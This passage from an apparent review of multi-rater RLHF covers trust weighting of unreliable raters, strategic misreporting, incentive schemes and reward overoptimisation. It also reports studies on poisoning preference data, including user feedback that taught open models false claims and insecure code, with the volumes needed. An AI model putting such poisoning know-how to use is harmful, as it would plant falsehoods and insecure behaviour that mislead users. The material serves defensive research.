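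The team measured how often each starting point led to the right direction, in simulations where they knew the true reward. Each of four raters labelled 256 pairs, and no two raters saw the same pair. Over 200 runs of each mixture, the shares of runs that ended in the right direction were:

| Raters | Stabilised start | Large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
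| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With a large random start, the direction had little to do with which raters were in the majority, so the 62.5% in the last row is not a sign of robustness. That start was also larger than most networks would have. When the initial gaps were about the size a standard network produces, the method still found the right direction in at least 92% of runs where reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones.

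A larger simulation covered all 66 ways to divide ten raters into reliable, random and adversarial ones. The stabilised version succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. It did little better than chance when the numbers were equal, and it failed when adversarial raters outnumbered reliable ones. Random raters made little difference except near a tie. The "reliable-majority condition" therefore requires reliable raters to outnumber only those who are consistently wrong, not all the other raters combined.

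Consistency matters for adversaries too. In another simulation, one of the four raters randomly reversed their choices half the time. That rater's trust weight settled near 0, because flipping such labels recovers no information.

### Results on simulated robots

Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots with three reliable raters and one adversary, averaging each result over ten runs. On Sweep-Into, in which a robot arm must push an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. RIME, a method that filters out suspicious comparisons, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. Ordinary PEBBLE and MCP, which mixes comparisons together to dilute errors, almost never succeeded. On Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800 points, while the best of the other three methods scored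 570. TriTrust-PBRL also kept a high success rate at opening a door, where PEBBLE's fell sharply.

When the fourth rater chose at random instead, all the methods learned and the differences between them were smaller. This comparison is fairer because RIME and MCP were not designed to handle a rater who is consistently wrong. Every rater in these tests was a program that behaved the same way throughout.

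In further Walker-Walk experiments, replacing a random rater with an adversary improved the score in three of four cases. With 500 comparisons, two reliable raters and three random ones produced a score of 263. Replacing one of the random raters with an adversary raised the score to 533, because the system could flip the adversary's labels and learn from them. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Where adversaries dominated the group, extra comparisons did not improve the score as they did in other groups.

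### Earlier ways to estimate trust

In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) estimated how often each trainer was right while an agent learned a small version of Pac-Man. Eight simulated trainers, with accuracies from 20% to 90%, marked the agent's moves as right or wrong, and the estimates converged on the true accuracies. With these estimates, a trainer who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time. When the system instead assumed that every trainer was 80% accurate, trainers with much lower accuracy severely damaged the agent's learning.

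This system was much less vulnerable to a reversed solution because the agent also received the game's own score, which gave it evidence independent of the trainers about which moves were good. A chatbot trained only on preferences has no comparable score.

Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, had no outside score. They used subjective logic, a way of calculating trust that keeps doubt separate from distrust. If a trainer has s units of supporting evidence and t units of opposing evidence, the system computes

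belief = s / (s + t + 2), disbelief = t / (s + t + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (s + t + 2)

and sets trust to belief plus half of the uncertainty. A new trainer has a trust score of 0.5, all of it from uncertainty. With 8 units of support and 2 against, the score is 0.75. With 80 and 20, it is 0.79, because much less uncertainty remains.

The system combines the trainers' votes, picks the more likely answer, and counts a trainer's agreement with that answer as evidence that the trainer is reliable. A confident decision adds more evidence than a close one. This works only if most trainers are right more often than chance, which Guo and colleagues assume.

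Their system also asks again about doubtful decisions. In a simulated maze with five trainers, it usually produced better policies than a version that asked once and kept the answer. It also did better than a version that asked about every move and used roughly ten times as much feedback, because repeated questions sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Why a less accurate rater can be worth asking

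Trust estimates can also guide which rater to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the system already knows each teacher's rationality coefficient. For each pair, the system calculates how much each teacher's answer is expected to reduce the error in its reward estimate, and asks the teacher with the largest expected reduction.

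The system sometimes chooses a less rational teacher. If A is better than B by an unknown amount, a perfectly rational teacher always picks A, whether the gap is tiny or huge. A teacher with a rationality coefficient of 1 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is half a point, and 95% of the time if it is 3 points, so how often this teacher picks B reveals the size of the gap.

The effect has a simple formula. If a teacher with coefficient a picks the better option with probability p, the information in one choice about the size of the gap is

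a² × p × (1 − p)

When the gap is 1 point, this is 0.20 for a teacher with a coefficient of 1, about 0.44 for one with 2.4, and less than 0.005 for one with 10. The most informative teacher is therefore one who is usually right but sometimes makes mistakes. The size of the gap matters in training because, under the KL penalty, it determines how strongly the policy favours the better answer. If the system only needs to know which answer is better, it should still ask the most rational teacher.

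This advantage depends on knowing the coefficient. If a teacher picks A 73% of the time and has a coefficient of 1, the gap is 1 point. If the system wrongly uses a coefficient of 2, it estimates the gap at half a point. Barnett and colleagues show that estimates converge on the true reward when the coefficients are known, finite and positive. Requiring positive coefficients excludes adversarial teachers.

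### Trust weights for language models

Methods for language models often start from a procedure that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It first estimates the right answers, for example by majority vote, and scores each rater against those estimates. It then weights the votes by these scores to get better estimates, and repeats until the estimates and scores barely change. This is an example of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating hidden facts and the quantities that depend on them.

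Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine this cycle with DPO and similar training methods. For each label, their method computes the probability that it is correct from the rater's estimated reliability q and from p, the probability that the current policy's implicit reward assigns to the same choice:

confidence = p × q / (p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q))

Suppose the policy gives a rater's choice a probability of 20%. If the rater's reliability is 90%, the confidence in the label is 69%, and training still mostly follows it. If the reliability is 60%, the confidence is 27%, and training moves mostly in the opposite direction. The rater's new reliability is the average confidence in their labels.

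RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO from 28.5% to 35.5%. But this experiment treated all the labels as coming from one rater, so the improvement came from trusting some labels less than others, rather than some raters less than others. The improvement also depended on the starting value for reliability, which was 90%. With starting values of 55%, 75% or 99%, the win rate was only about 31%.

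The better test of trust in individuals used MultiPref, a dataset of judgments from 227 identified raters. On this dataset, RE-PO raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.7% to 41.1% and the Mistral model's from 28.8% to 31.8%.

Cao and colleagues also proved that their estimates converge on each rater's true reliability, but only if the policy's probabilities already match people's real preferences. They warn that the method could give high confidence to incorrect labels if the policy starts out badly wrong.

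A related method, reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO), from *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), keeps more detail about each rater. For each possible right answer ("A", "B" or "tie"), it estimates how often the rater gives each of the three answers. This can identify someone who answers "tie" to avoid choosing. It then infers the most likely answer to each comparison and drops the ties. Pairs on which reliable raters agree get more weight in training. With the formula's scaling constant set to 1, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88, and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable raters gets 0.51.

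On MultiPref, RGPO raised the length-corrected win rate of a Llama model trained with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the estimates of rater reliability and kept only the weighting by agreement. Some of the gain may come from dropping disputed pairs, since RGPO classified 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a plain majority vote. But dropping the pairs that raters said they were least confident about raised the win rate only to 36.1%, so it matters which pairs are dropped. Most of the other gains were also modest, and a few scores fell.

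Reliability estimates need careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores in MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few items, so a system that removed those raters would be acting on a lack of evidence rather than on poor work. HelpSteer2, the other dataset they used, doesn't identify raters, so they treated each position in the list of judgments as one person. One position may contain the work of many people, which makes the gains on that dataset weak evidence for trusting individuals differently.

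Reliability-aware preference learning (RAPL), which Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan introduced in 2025, weights individual judgments rather than raters. According to Hosseini and colleagues, it estimates how reliable each judgment is and uses the estimate to train the reward model. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a similar change to the Bradley-Terry model so that it accounts for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. In a test where raters were likely to make mistakes, the resulting preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy. This approach can help when the whole pool of raters is weak. For example, quick judgments about a technical claim deserve little weight if no rater can check it without an hour's research.

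### When the minority is right

Estimating trust from agreement is unreliable when most raters are wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions built into RLHF, including that combining judgments recovers the true signal when raters disagree. When that assumption fails, trust weights can make the error worse.

Suppose ten raters compare answers. On 80% of the pairs, all ten pick the right one. On the other 20%, one answer is fluent but false. Seven raters believe it, and three check the facts and reject it. A system that scores raters by agreement with the majority will rate the seven as 100% accurate and the three as 80% accurate, when their true accuracies are 80% and 100%. If fluent falsehoods appear in 60% of the next policy's pairs, the three careful raters will agree with the majority only 40% of the time. Their log-odds weight will then be −0.405,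 so the system will count their votes for the opposite answer.

Estimating trust and reward together doesn't remove the problem, because a reward that matches the seven raters explains most of the labels. A minority may also want something different. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that flipping a dissenter's labels could override valid preferences when people have different goals.

For questions of fact, developers can mix in check items whose answers they have established independently. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) tested 20 people on short visual and audio tasks with objective answers, before asking them to label how engaging some material was. The tests predicted with 80% accuracy which of them would label reliably. A short test gives only a rough estimate. On 20 check items, someone who is right 80% of the time could easily score anywhere between 62% and 98%. With 400 items, the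 range narrows to 76% to 84%.

Far fewer items can show whether the whole reward is reversed. If a correctly oriented reward model agrees with each check item 80% of the time, a majority of 11 items will indicate the right direction in about 99% of cases. But the check items have to include the kind of mistake that matters. In the example with ten raters, all ten would score perfectly on ordinary questions, and only questions with a fluent false answer would reveal the difference between them.

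Trust can also vary by subject. Suppose a doctor is right 95% of the time on medical questions and 60% of the time on poetry. With equal numbers of each, their overall accuracy is 77.5%, which gives every vote a log-odds weight of 1.24. The weight should be 2.94 on medical questions and 0.41 on poetry. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) estimates reliability separately for each item. In a test that mixed narrow experts, broad experts, random raters and adversaries, its method generally rated the narrow experts as highly reliable in their own fields. This can protect a specialist whom the majority often outvotes, but it leaves fewer labels for estimating each weight, and the method still has to learn who is right in each field. Hosseini and colleagues note that a 2025 system by Czempin and colleagues, which adjusts trust to the context,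 relies on a small set of trusted judgments to decide which version of the model to keep.

When raters differ in taste, developers could learn a separate reward for each group. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split between short and long answers, a single reward makes the smaller group look unreliable even if its members never make mistakes. With two rewards, each group is consistent with its own reward, and the trust weights measure only the mistakes within each group. The developers then have to decide which reward to use for each user. Separate rewards would not help with factual errors, because a group that shared a false belief would get a reward that favours that belief.

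### How an early mistake in trust persists

Hosseini and colleagues point out that in repeated training, later data depend on the trust weights. This makes an error in one weight harder to correct.

Suppose most of the labels in the first batch come from people who like confident answers. The reward model learns to favour confidence. Raters who prefer well-placed caution disagree with it, so their trust weights fall. The new policy then answers almost everything confidently. In the next round, raters mostly compare one confident answer with another, so the cautious raters have few chances to show that they were right. Their trust weights stay low, and the reward model continues to favour confidence.

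The first batch has a large influence because trust can settle quickly. In TriTrust-PBRL's simulations with partly adversarial raters, the adversary's weight reached its final level within the first few dozen of 400 updates. Every label also counts equally at the start. The simulated raters all gave the same number of labels, but in a real project one prolific rater could outweigh several others who had labelled less and set the initial direction.

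RE-PO can preserve an error in a different way, because it uses the policy's own probabilities to estimate whether each label is correct. If a rater is 90% reliable and the policy gives their label a probability of 20%, the confidence in that label is 69%. If another round of training on the same error lowers the policy's probability to 2%, the confidence falls to 16%. Although the rater hasn't changed, the method now treats the label as probably wrong and lowers its estimate of the rater's reliability, which gives their next correction less weight.

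Asking again helps only if the system is uncertain. Guo and colleagues define the confidence of a decision as the difference between the probabilities of the two answers, and they ask a second question with a probability of 1 minus that confidence. A decision split 95% to 5% therefore has only a 10% chance of review, even if it rests on a mistake that most of the raters share. Yamagata and colleagues instead discount the precision of their earlier estimate by 2% at each update, so that the estimate can keep changing and old errors can fade, provided that the new evidence doesn't repeat them. To help avoid such repetition, developers can write new check items from the latest policy's outputs, continue to show some pairs to raters with low trust, and recalculate every trust weight from the original labels rather than from the previous round's weights.

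## Raters who try to steer the model

The adversaries in the robot simulations picked the worse option every time, so their answers were easy to recognise and to reverse with a negative trust weight. A person who wants to change what a chatbot says about one company can be less predictable, misreporting only on the comparisons that matter to them and judging everything else honestly.

Careless raters do less damage than raters who try to steer the model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless rater as someone who considers some pairs properly and flips a coin on the rest. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a lead of 20 percentage points. If a tenth of the raters start flipping coins, the lead falls to 18 points. If that tenth always picks B instead, the lead falls to 8 points, and if a sixth of the raters always pick B, it disappears. Extra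 labels would not correct this distortion, just as they would not correct a shared bias.

### How exaggeration moves the result

Three raters score an answer 2, 5 and 6, and the system uses the average, 4.3. The rater who said 6 wants the result to be as close to 6 as possible, and can raise it to 5.7 by reporting 10. The rater who said 2 has the same reason to report 0. If the system uses the median instead, the result is 5 whether the top rater reports 6 or 10. That rater could change it only by reporting a score below 5, which would move it further from 6.

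Raters who choose between two answers can't give an extreme score, but they can exaggerate over many choices by always picking the answer they prefer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who values A 1 point above B picks A about 73% of the time. If they pick A every time, the fitted reward gap will be much larger.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences about answers they don't care about. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, standard reward learning behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many comparisons they win. Suppose five raters each compare every pair of three answers. Three raters rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. If all five answer honestly, A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none. If the two who favour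 B pretend to prefer C to A, A drops to 6 wins and B comes first with 7, although most raters still prefer A to B.

### What honesty costs in quality

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked whether a training method could remove these incentives. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a final policy that is better by their own true reward by labelling dishonestly, whatever labels the others give.

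Neither of the two existing methods they examined passes. In one of their examples, answer A is worth 0.5 to each of two raters, here called Ana and Ben, while answer B is worth 0.75 to Ana and nothing to Ben. A method that maximises total reward chooses A, for a total of 1. But if Ana labels as though each answer were worth more than twice its true value to her, B appears to have the higher total and the method chooses it. Ana gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad.

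Strategyproofness can also reduce total reward. With k raters, the policy from any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case, and more data doesn't raise this limit. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two options fixed in advance. Following one voter gives a poor result when everyone else wants the opposite, and the two fixed options may be answers that nobody likes.

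The median escaped this problem in the three-rater example because every score lay on a single line and each rater wanted the result near their own score. Real answers differ in many ways at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore add assumptions that allow a median to work on each feature separately. Their method has three steps:

- It estimates each rater's reward from that rater's labels alone, as a set of weights on known features of the answers, with a margin of error around the estimate.
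- It takes the median weight across raters for each feature.
- It scores every possible policy by the lowest value consistent with the margins of error, and chooses the policy with the highest such score.

The most a rater can gain by lying then shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater. Four times as many labels halve it. Leaving out constants and how well the data cover the best policy, the policy falls short of the best one by at most about

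√(d/k) + k × √(d/n)

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must supply four times as many labels to keep the second term unchanged, which means eight times as many labels in total.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of features that the developers already know. The policy must be able to adjust every feature independently, so the guarantee fails if answers can become more accurate only by becoming longer. Each rater's comparisons must also be informative about every policy that a rater could produce by lying, whereas ordinary guarantees need good data only about the best policy.

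Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, instead count only which answer to each question a rater prefers, not how strongly, so exaggerating achieves nothing. One rule of this type answers each question as a randomly chosen rater would. They prove that if raters always pick the answer they prefer, ordinary RLHF on pooled labels behaves like this rule and is strategyproof.

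This result differs from the Borda example because the two assume different policies. If the model gives each answer roughly as often as raters chose it, the two raters who pretend to prefer C to A will see more of C when the options are A and C, so they gain nothing by lying. If training instead turns a 60–40 split into a model that gives one answer 98% of the time, as in the earlier example of short and long answers, only which answer wins matters, and lying can help again. The proof also requires the model to face the same mix of questions that the raters saw.

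Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences can hurt a small group that cares intensely about something when the majority slightly prefers the opposite. In theory, the loss of total welfare has no limit, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss on four datasets of real choices, one of which covered 2,387 people's judgments of language-model answers. On that dataset, some people still ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random.

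### Paying for honest labels

Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that when training maximises total reward, groups usually gain by misreporting unless payments offset the gain. The classic remedy, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges each participant for the loss their report causes to others. Ana's exaggeration leaves Ben 0.5 worse off, so she would pay 0.5 to gain 0.25. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies such charges for people who give comparisons rather than numerical values. Charges could suit companies that share a model, but paid annotators expect to receive money.

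Developers can base annotators' pay on check items with known answers, an approach that *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) examines, but questions of preference have no known answers. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would have to inspect to tell a careful rater from a careless one. On three of four datasets, the expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater, because most of the pairs were close calls. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that could afford that much inspection could have the experts do the labelling instead.

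One proposal is to show raters some pairs twice and pay them for consistency, but this detects carelessness rather than manipulation. A rater who judges 80% of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest would match their own earlier choices about 90% of the time, assuming their careful judgments never changed. A rater who always favours the same company would match 100% of the time.

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to other people's. Simple agreement is a poor basis for payment because it rewards raters for guessing the majority view, as Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Suppose 80% of answers are "safe" and 20% are "harmful", and when one rater judges an item harmful, a second rater agrees 40% of the time. The first rater would earn more by answering "safe", which would match the second rater's answer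 60% of the time.

One solution is to pay more for matching on rarer answers. If a match pays 1 divided by the answer's overall frequency, matching on "safe" pays 1.25 and matching on "harmful" pays 5. The rater who thinks the item is harmful now expects 2.00 for saying so and 0.75 for saying "safe". A rater who thinks an item is safe also expects more for answering honestly.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) introduces a version for comparisons. If Ana says that A is better than B, she earns a bonus if another rater prefers some third answer C to B, and pays a penalty if another rater prefers C to A. If she is right, B is probably weak and A is probably strong, so the bonus is more likely than the penalty. A rater who answers without looking gets nothing on average. Because the method needs comparisons of all three pairs, it can require up to six times as many comparisons. Honest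 reporting paid better than misreporting on real data about sushi and music preferences, even though those data did not fit the theory perfectly.

These schemes have several requirements:

- The other raters must be honest. If everyone reverses their choices, the payments in *Carrot and Stick* are the same as if everyone had told the truth.
- Raters must share a broadly similar view of quality, or their answers will reveal little about one another's.
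- Pay must rise in proportion to the score. Suppose a company instead gives a bonus only for a score of 5 on one randomly chosen item. In the example above, an honest rater wins it 8% of the time, and one who always says "harmful" wins it 20% of the time.
- The rater must have no larger stake in the result. A company that would profit from better publicity can afford to lose a few dollars in labelling fees.

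### How much corrupted feedback is enough

*PoisonBench* (2024) tested language models with preference data that was 0.01% to 5% corrupted, and found that even a minimal amount of corruption could substantially change a model's behaviour. Robust DPO was more vulnerable than other methods, presumably because it assumes that labels flip at random. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that larger models are not inherently safer. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) develops versions of DPO for flips that an attacker chooses, and includes tests in which developers misjudge how many flips to expect.

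Many of these studies assume an attacker with access to the training data, but ordinary chatbot users can only write prompts and rate the replies. In 2022, *Learning New Skills after Deployment* warned that such users might teach a deployed model misinformation or toxic behaviour. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in a laboratory that simulated user feedback could do this to open-weight models with 7 billion parameters.

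With 200 corrupted items among 2,000, the main model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of two-option questions, compared with 5% before. For false financial news, the number of corrupted items mattered more than their share. A hundred corrupted items mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a 73% success rate, against a baseline of 34%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a release test of general ability alone would have missed the problem.

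The results were weaker when the model wrote its own answers. It produced insecure code in 60% of programming tasks, but false facts and news did not appear at ordinary volumes of corrupted feedback. In a preliminary run with 5,000 corrupted items out of 10,000, they appeared in 16% of answers. Most experiments used a training method based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With direct preference optimization (DPO), the rates were only 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues did not test any defences or a commercial system, which might filter such feedback.

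### Defences and their costs

If the number of corrupted items matters most, one defence is to limit how many items each account can contribute. With a cap of five per update, a hundred corrupted items would require 20 accounts instead of one. But it would also discard 195 of the 200 corrections that a conscientious specialist might send. The cap works only if accounts are hard to create, and using identity checks to make them harder to create would discourage some honest users.

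Provenance records store the account, date and model version behind each piece of feedback. They allow developers to trace a strange new behaviour to its source, remove the labels behind it and retrain, but they don't prevent manipulation. This process takes computing time and requires keeping data that link people to their conversations.

Developers can also keep a group of trusted raters whose labels never enter training, and compare each new reward model with those labels. A manipulator can't influence the trusted labels through ordinary feedback. But if the manipulated topic accounts for 1% of prompts, a random sample of 300 will contain only about three on that topic. Developers therefore have to guess which topics someone might want to influence and add extra prompts on them. The trusted raters' own biases also become part of the standard.

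Removing every suspicious rater can change the result more than developers intend. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* analyzed two datasets and found that excluding highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Holding feedback before using it gives reviewers time to notice a burst of similar feedback from new accounts. But if developers update the model weekly and hold feedback for four weeks, each update uses reactions to a model at least four versions old, and genuine errors take at least four weeks longer to correct.

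### What repeated rounds change

A manipulator who can see each updated model learns which reports worked and can adjust the next ones. They can also build up trust with honest labels and then use it to pass off false ones. Suppose a rater is right on 90% of ordinary items and gives 400 labels, 20 of them deliberate lies about one company. Their overall accuracy falls only to 85.5% and their log-odds weight falls from 2.20 to 1.77, so the system still gives them more weight than most raters.

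Where trust depends on agreement, raters may also misreport simply to gain influence. Hao and Duan (2026) proved in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that, under the usual expectation-maximisation methods, raters can raise their weights by copying the majority. Using the median does not solve this in repeated rounds because it never gives the most accurate rater full weight, so the loss continues even if everyone is honest.

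Their alternative asks each rater for a probability, waits until the truth is known, and multiplies the rater's weight by

1 − α × (reported probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose a driver believes there is a 60% chance that a road is congested. Reporting 60% gives an expected squared error of 0.24, while reporting 80% gives 0.28, so exaggeration costs influence. Over many rounds, the system's average error approaches that of the best single rater.

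This works for traffic because road sensors eventually reveal the answer, but it would not work for tone or political balance. The proof also assumes that raters want influence for its own sake. Someone who wants to change one particular answer may willingly give up their weight to do it.

Repeated feedback gives the defender a record of each rater. In the example of the 20 lies, developers can spot the problem much more easily from accuracy by topic than from overall accuracy. An honest rater who is right 90% of the time has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting five independent check items in a row wrong. If developers run this check on 1,000 such raters for 100 topics each, they should expect about one false alarm, so a person should review each flagged case before the system acts on it.

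A manipulator can escape a bad record by opening a new account. Developers can respond by giving new accounts less weight, but this also reduces the influence of honest newcomers. Under Hao and Duan's rule, with 50 raters and 100 planned rounds, a newcomer who starts with half an established rater's weight can take up to 38 rounds to overtake that rater, even if the newcomer's average squared error is lower by 0.1. With weekly updates, that is almost nine months.

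## Updating the reward model and the policy from round to round

After the first round, developers have a set of comparisons, a reward model and a trained policy, and they can carry each into the next round or discard it. In its weekly system, Anthropic kept every comparison but trained a new reward model each round and restarted the policy from the same initial model.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested these choices one at a time in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, which they describe as the first systematic study of overoptimisation over several rounds.

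### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Each run had four rounds. In each round, the current policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters picked the better one. The team trained a smaller reward model on those choices (70 million parameters in most runs, 160 million in others), then used PPO to train the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both reward models.

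They ran every configuration with eight random seeds except one, which had four. A single run took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor, plus 18 hours to score the results with the gold model. The weight on the KL penalty, β, was 0.0001, so a policy with a KL of 200 lost only 0.02 points. That left the policy free to overoptimise, which the team wanted to observe.

In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the initial model each round, the fourth-round scores stayed positive at the same KL. Under this setup, the gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores also narrowed from round to round. For most methods, the gains flattened after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every configuration. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online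 textbook on RLHF, considers some overoptimisation unavoidable, because the reward is itself a learned model.

### Why average scores miss the problem

Researchers usually detect overoptimisation by comparing the reward model's mean score with the gold model's. But training pushes a policy towards the few answers that score highest, and errors on a few answers barely change the mean.

Suppose two reward models score the same 100 answers. The first gives 50 of them a score of 1 and the other 50 a score of −1. The second gives 99 answers a score of −0.1 and one answer a score of 9.95. Both sets have an average of about 0 and a variance of about 1. A policy trained on the first would learn to produce the 50 high-scoring answers more often, while a policy trained on the second would learn to favor a single answer, whose high score might be a mistake.

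Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of scores. They first rescaled each model's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change which policies score best. They then calculated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This measure gives every pair of scores a similarity, which is 1 when the scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its square is

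average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the two distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the result is zero, apart from sampling error. In the example above, it would be well above zero.

In the experiment, the MMD between the small reward model and the gold model fell early in each round, as the policy came to resemble the one that had produced the latest comparisons. It then rose as the KL divergence grew. It rose most steeply in the first round, but it rose in all four, even where the average scores had moved close together.

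The MMD is also limited, because it doesn't take into account which answer received which score. A reward model that ranked every answer in reverse order could have the same score distribution as the gold model. A low MMD therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy. Reward models trained on only the latest comparisons had a consistently low MMD in the fourth round, yet they produced worse policies than reward models trained on all the comparisons.

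### Which comparisons to reuse

The simplest option is to pool each round's comparisons with all the earlier ones, which Li and colleagues present as the standard procedure in online training. Developers can also use only the latest batch, which comes from a policy close to the current one, or draw an equal sample from every batch so that the training set stays the same size.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results from pooling. Its advantage in gold score was clearest at KL values between 50 and 200, and the methods already ranked in the same order by the second round. Sampling from all the batches did slightly better than using the same number of comparisons from the latest batch alone. This suggests that older comparisons were about as useful as new ones, and that most of pooling's advantage probably came from its larger training set. Including each instruction only once in the sample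 made little difference.

With pooling, the amount of training data grows every round. Over four rounds, the reward models trained on 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons. That is 10,000 in total, compared with 4,000 for the other options. All three options need the same number of new labels.

Pooling also keeps old mistakes. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tracked how often a policy showed a bias that its preference data had rewarded. The study ran five rounds, pooling all the comparisons and restarting from the initial model each time. For each new batch, the policy wrote four answers to each of 2,560 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. The bias grew about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth, and only the fifth round largely suppressed it, with some loss in win rate. The delay makes sense because new batches dilute a bad one slowly.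 If all batches are the same size, the first still supplies a third of the data in round three and a fifth in round five. Dilution also works only if the new labels don't share the bias.

Developers could instead keep the old comparisons but change how much each one counts. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with importance weights, which need no new labels. For each of the two answers in a comparison, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that wrote it. They then multiply the two ratios to get the comparison's weight in the reward model's loss. If both answers have become twice as likely, the comparison counts four times as much.

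The weights help because a reward model can rarely match the true reward everywhere. They make it most accurate on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. The team proved that without such a correction, even unlimited comparisons from the initial policy may not lead to the best policy. With the correction, the reward model approaches the best available one for the current policy as comparisons accumulate. Retraining it after every policy update would take too much computing, so the method retrains it in stages. The method did better than standard PPO training and DPO on a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

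Importance weights become unstable as the policy moves away from the old data. If each token in a 500-token answer becomes 1% more likely, the whole answer becomes 145 times as likely, and a comparison of two such answers gets a weight of about 21,000. Extreme weights waste data. If 999 comparisons have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the set is worth about four equally weighted comparisons by a standard formula for effective sample size. Ackermann and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, the same set is worth about 530 comparisons, but the correction is only partial. Weighting also can't show how raters would judge a kind of answer they have never seen.

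*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also avoids new labels. During PPO, it adapts the reward model to the current policy's unlabelled answers, and it reports faster training and better results on a separate test set.

Such methods can postpone the next batch of labels, but developers still have to decide when to collect it. Casper and colleagues write that collecting new labels too soon wastes information in the old ones, while waiting too long lets the policy move into areas where the reward model is unreliable.

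### Whether to keep the old reward models

By the fourth round, developers have four reward models. They can use only the newest, or combine them in one of three ways:

- An ensemble scores each answer with every model and takes the average.
- Worst-case optimisation also runs every model, but takes the lowest score.
- Weight averaging averages the models' parameters to make a single model, which is cheaper to run. (These weights are a network's internal numbers and have nothing to do with trust weights.)

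Suppose the first reward model mistakenly gives an answer 5 points and the three later models each give it 1. The ensemble's average score is 2, which is still inflated by the first model's mistake, while the lowest score is 1, which is not. But if the first model gives a good new kind of answer 0 points and the later ones each give it 3, the lowest score is 0. Worst-case optimisation, which uses the lowest score, therefore protects against overrated answers, but a low score from any one model can rule out a good answer.

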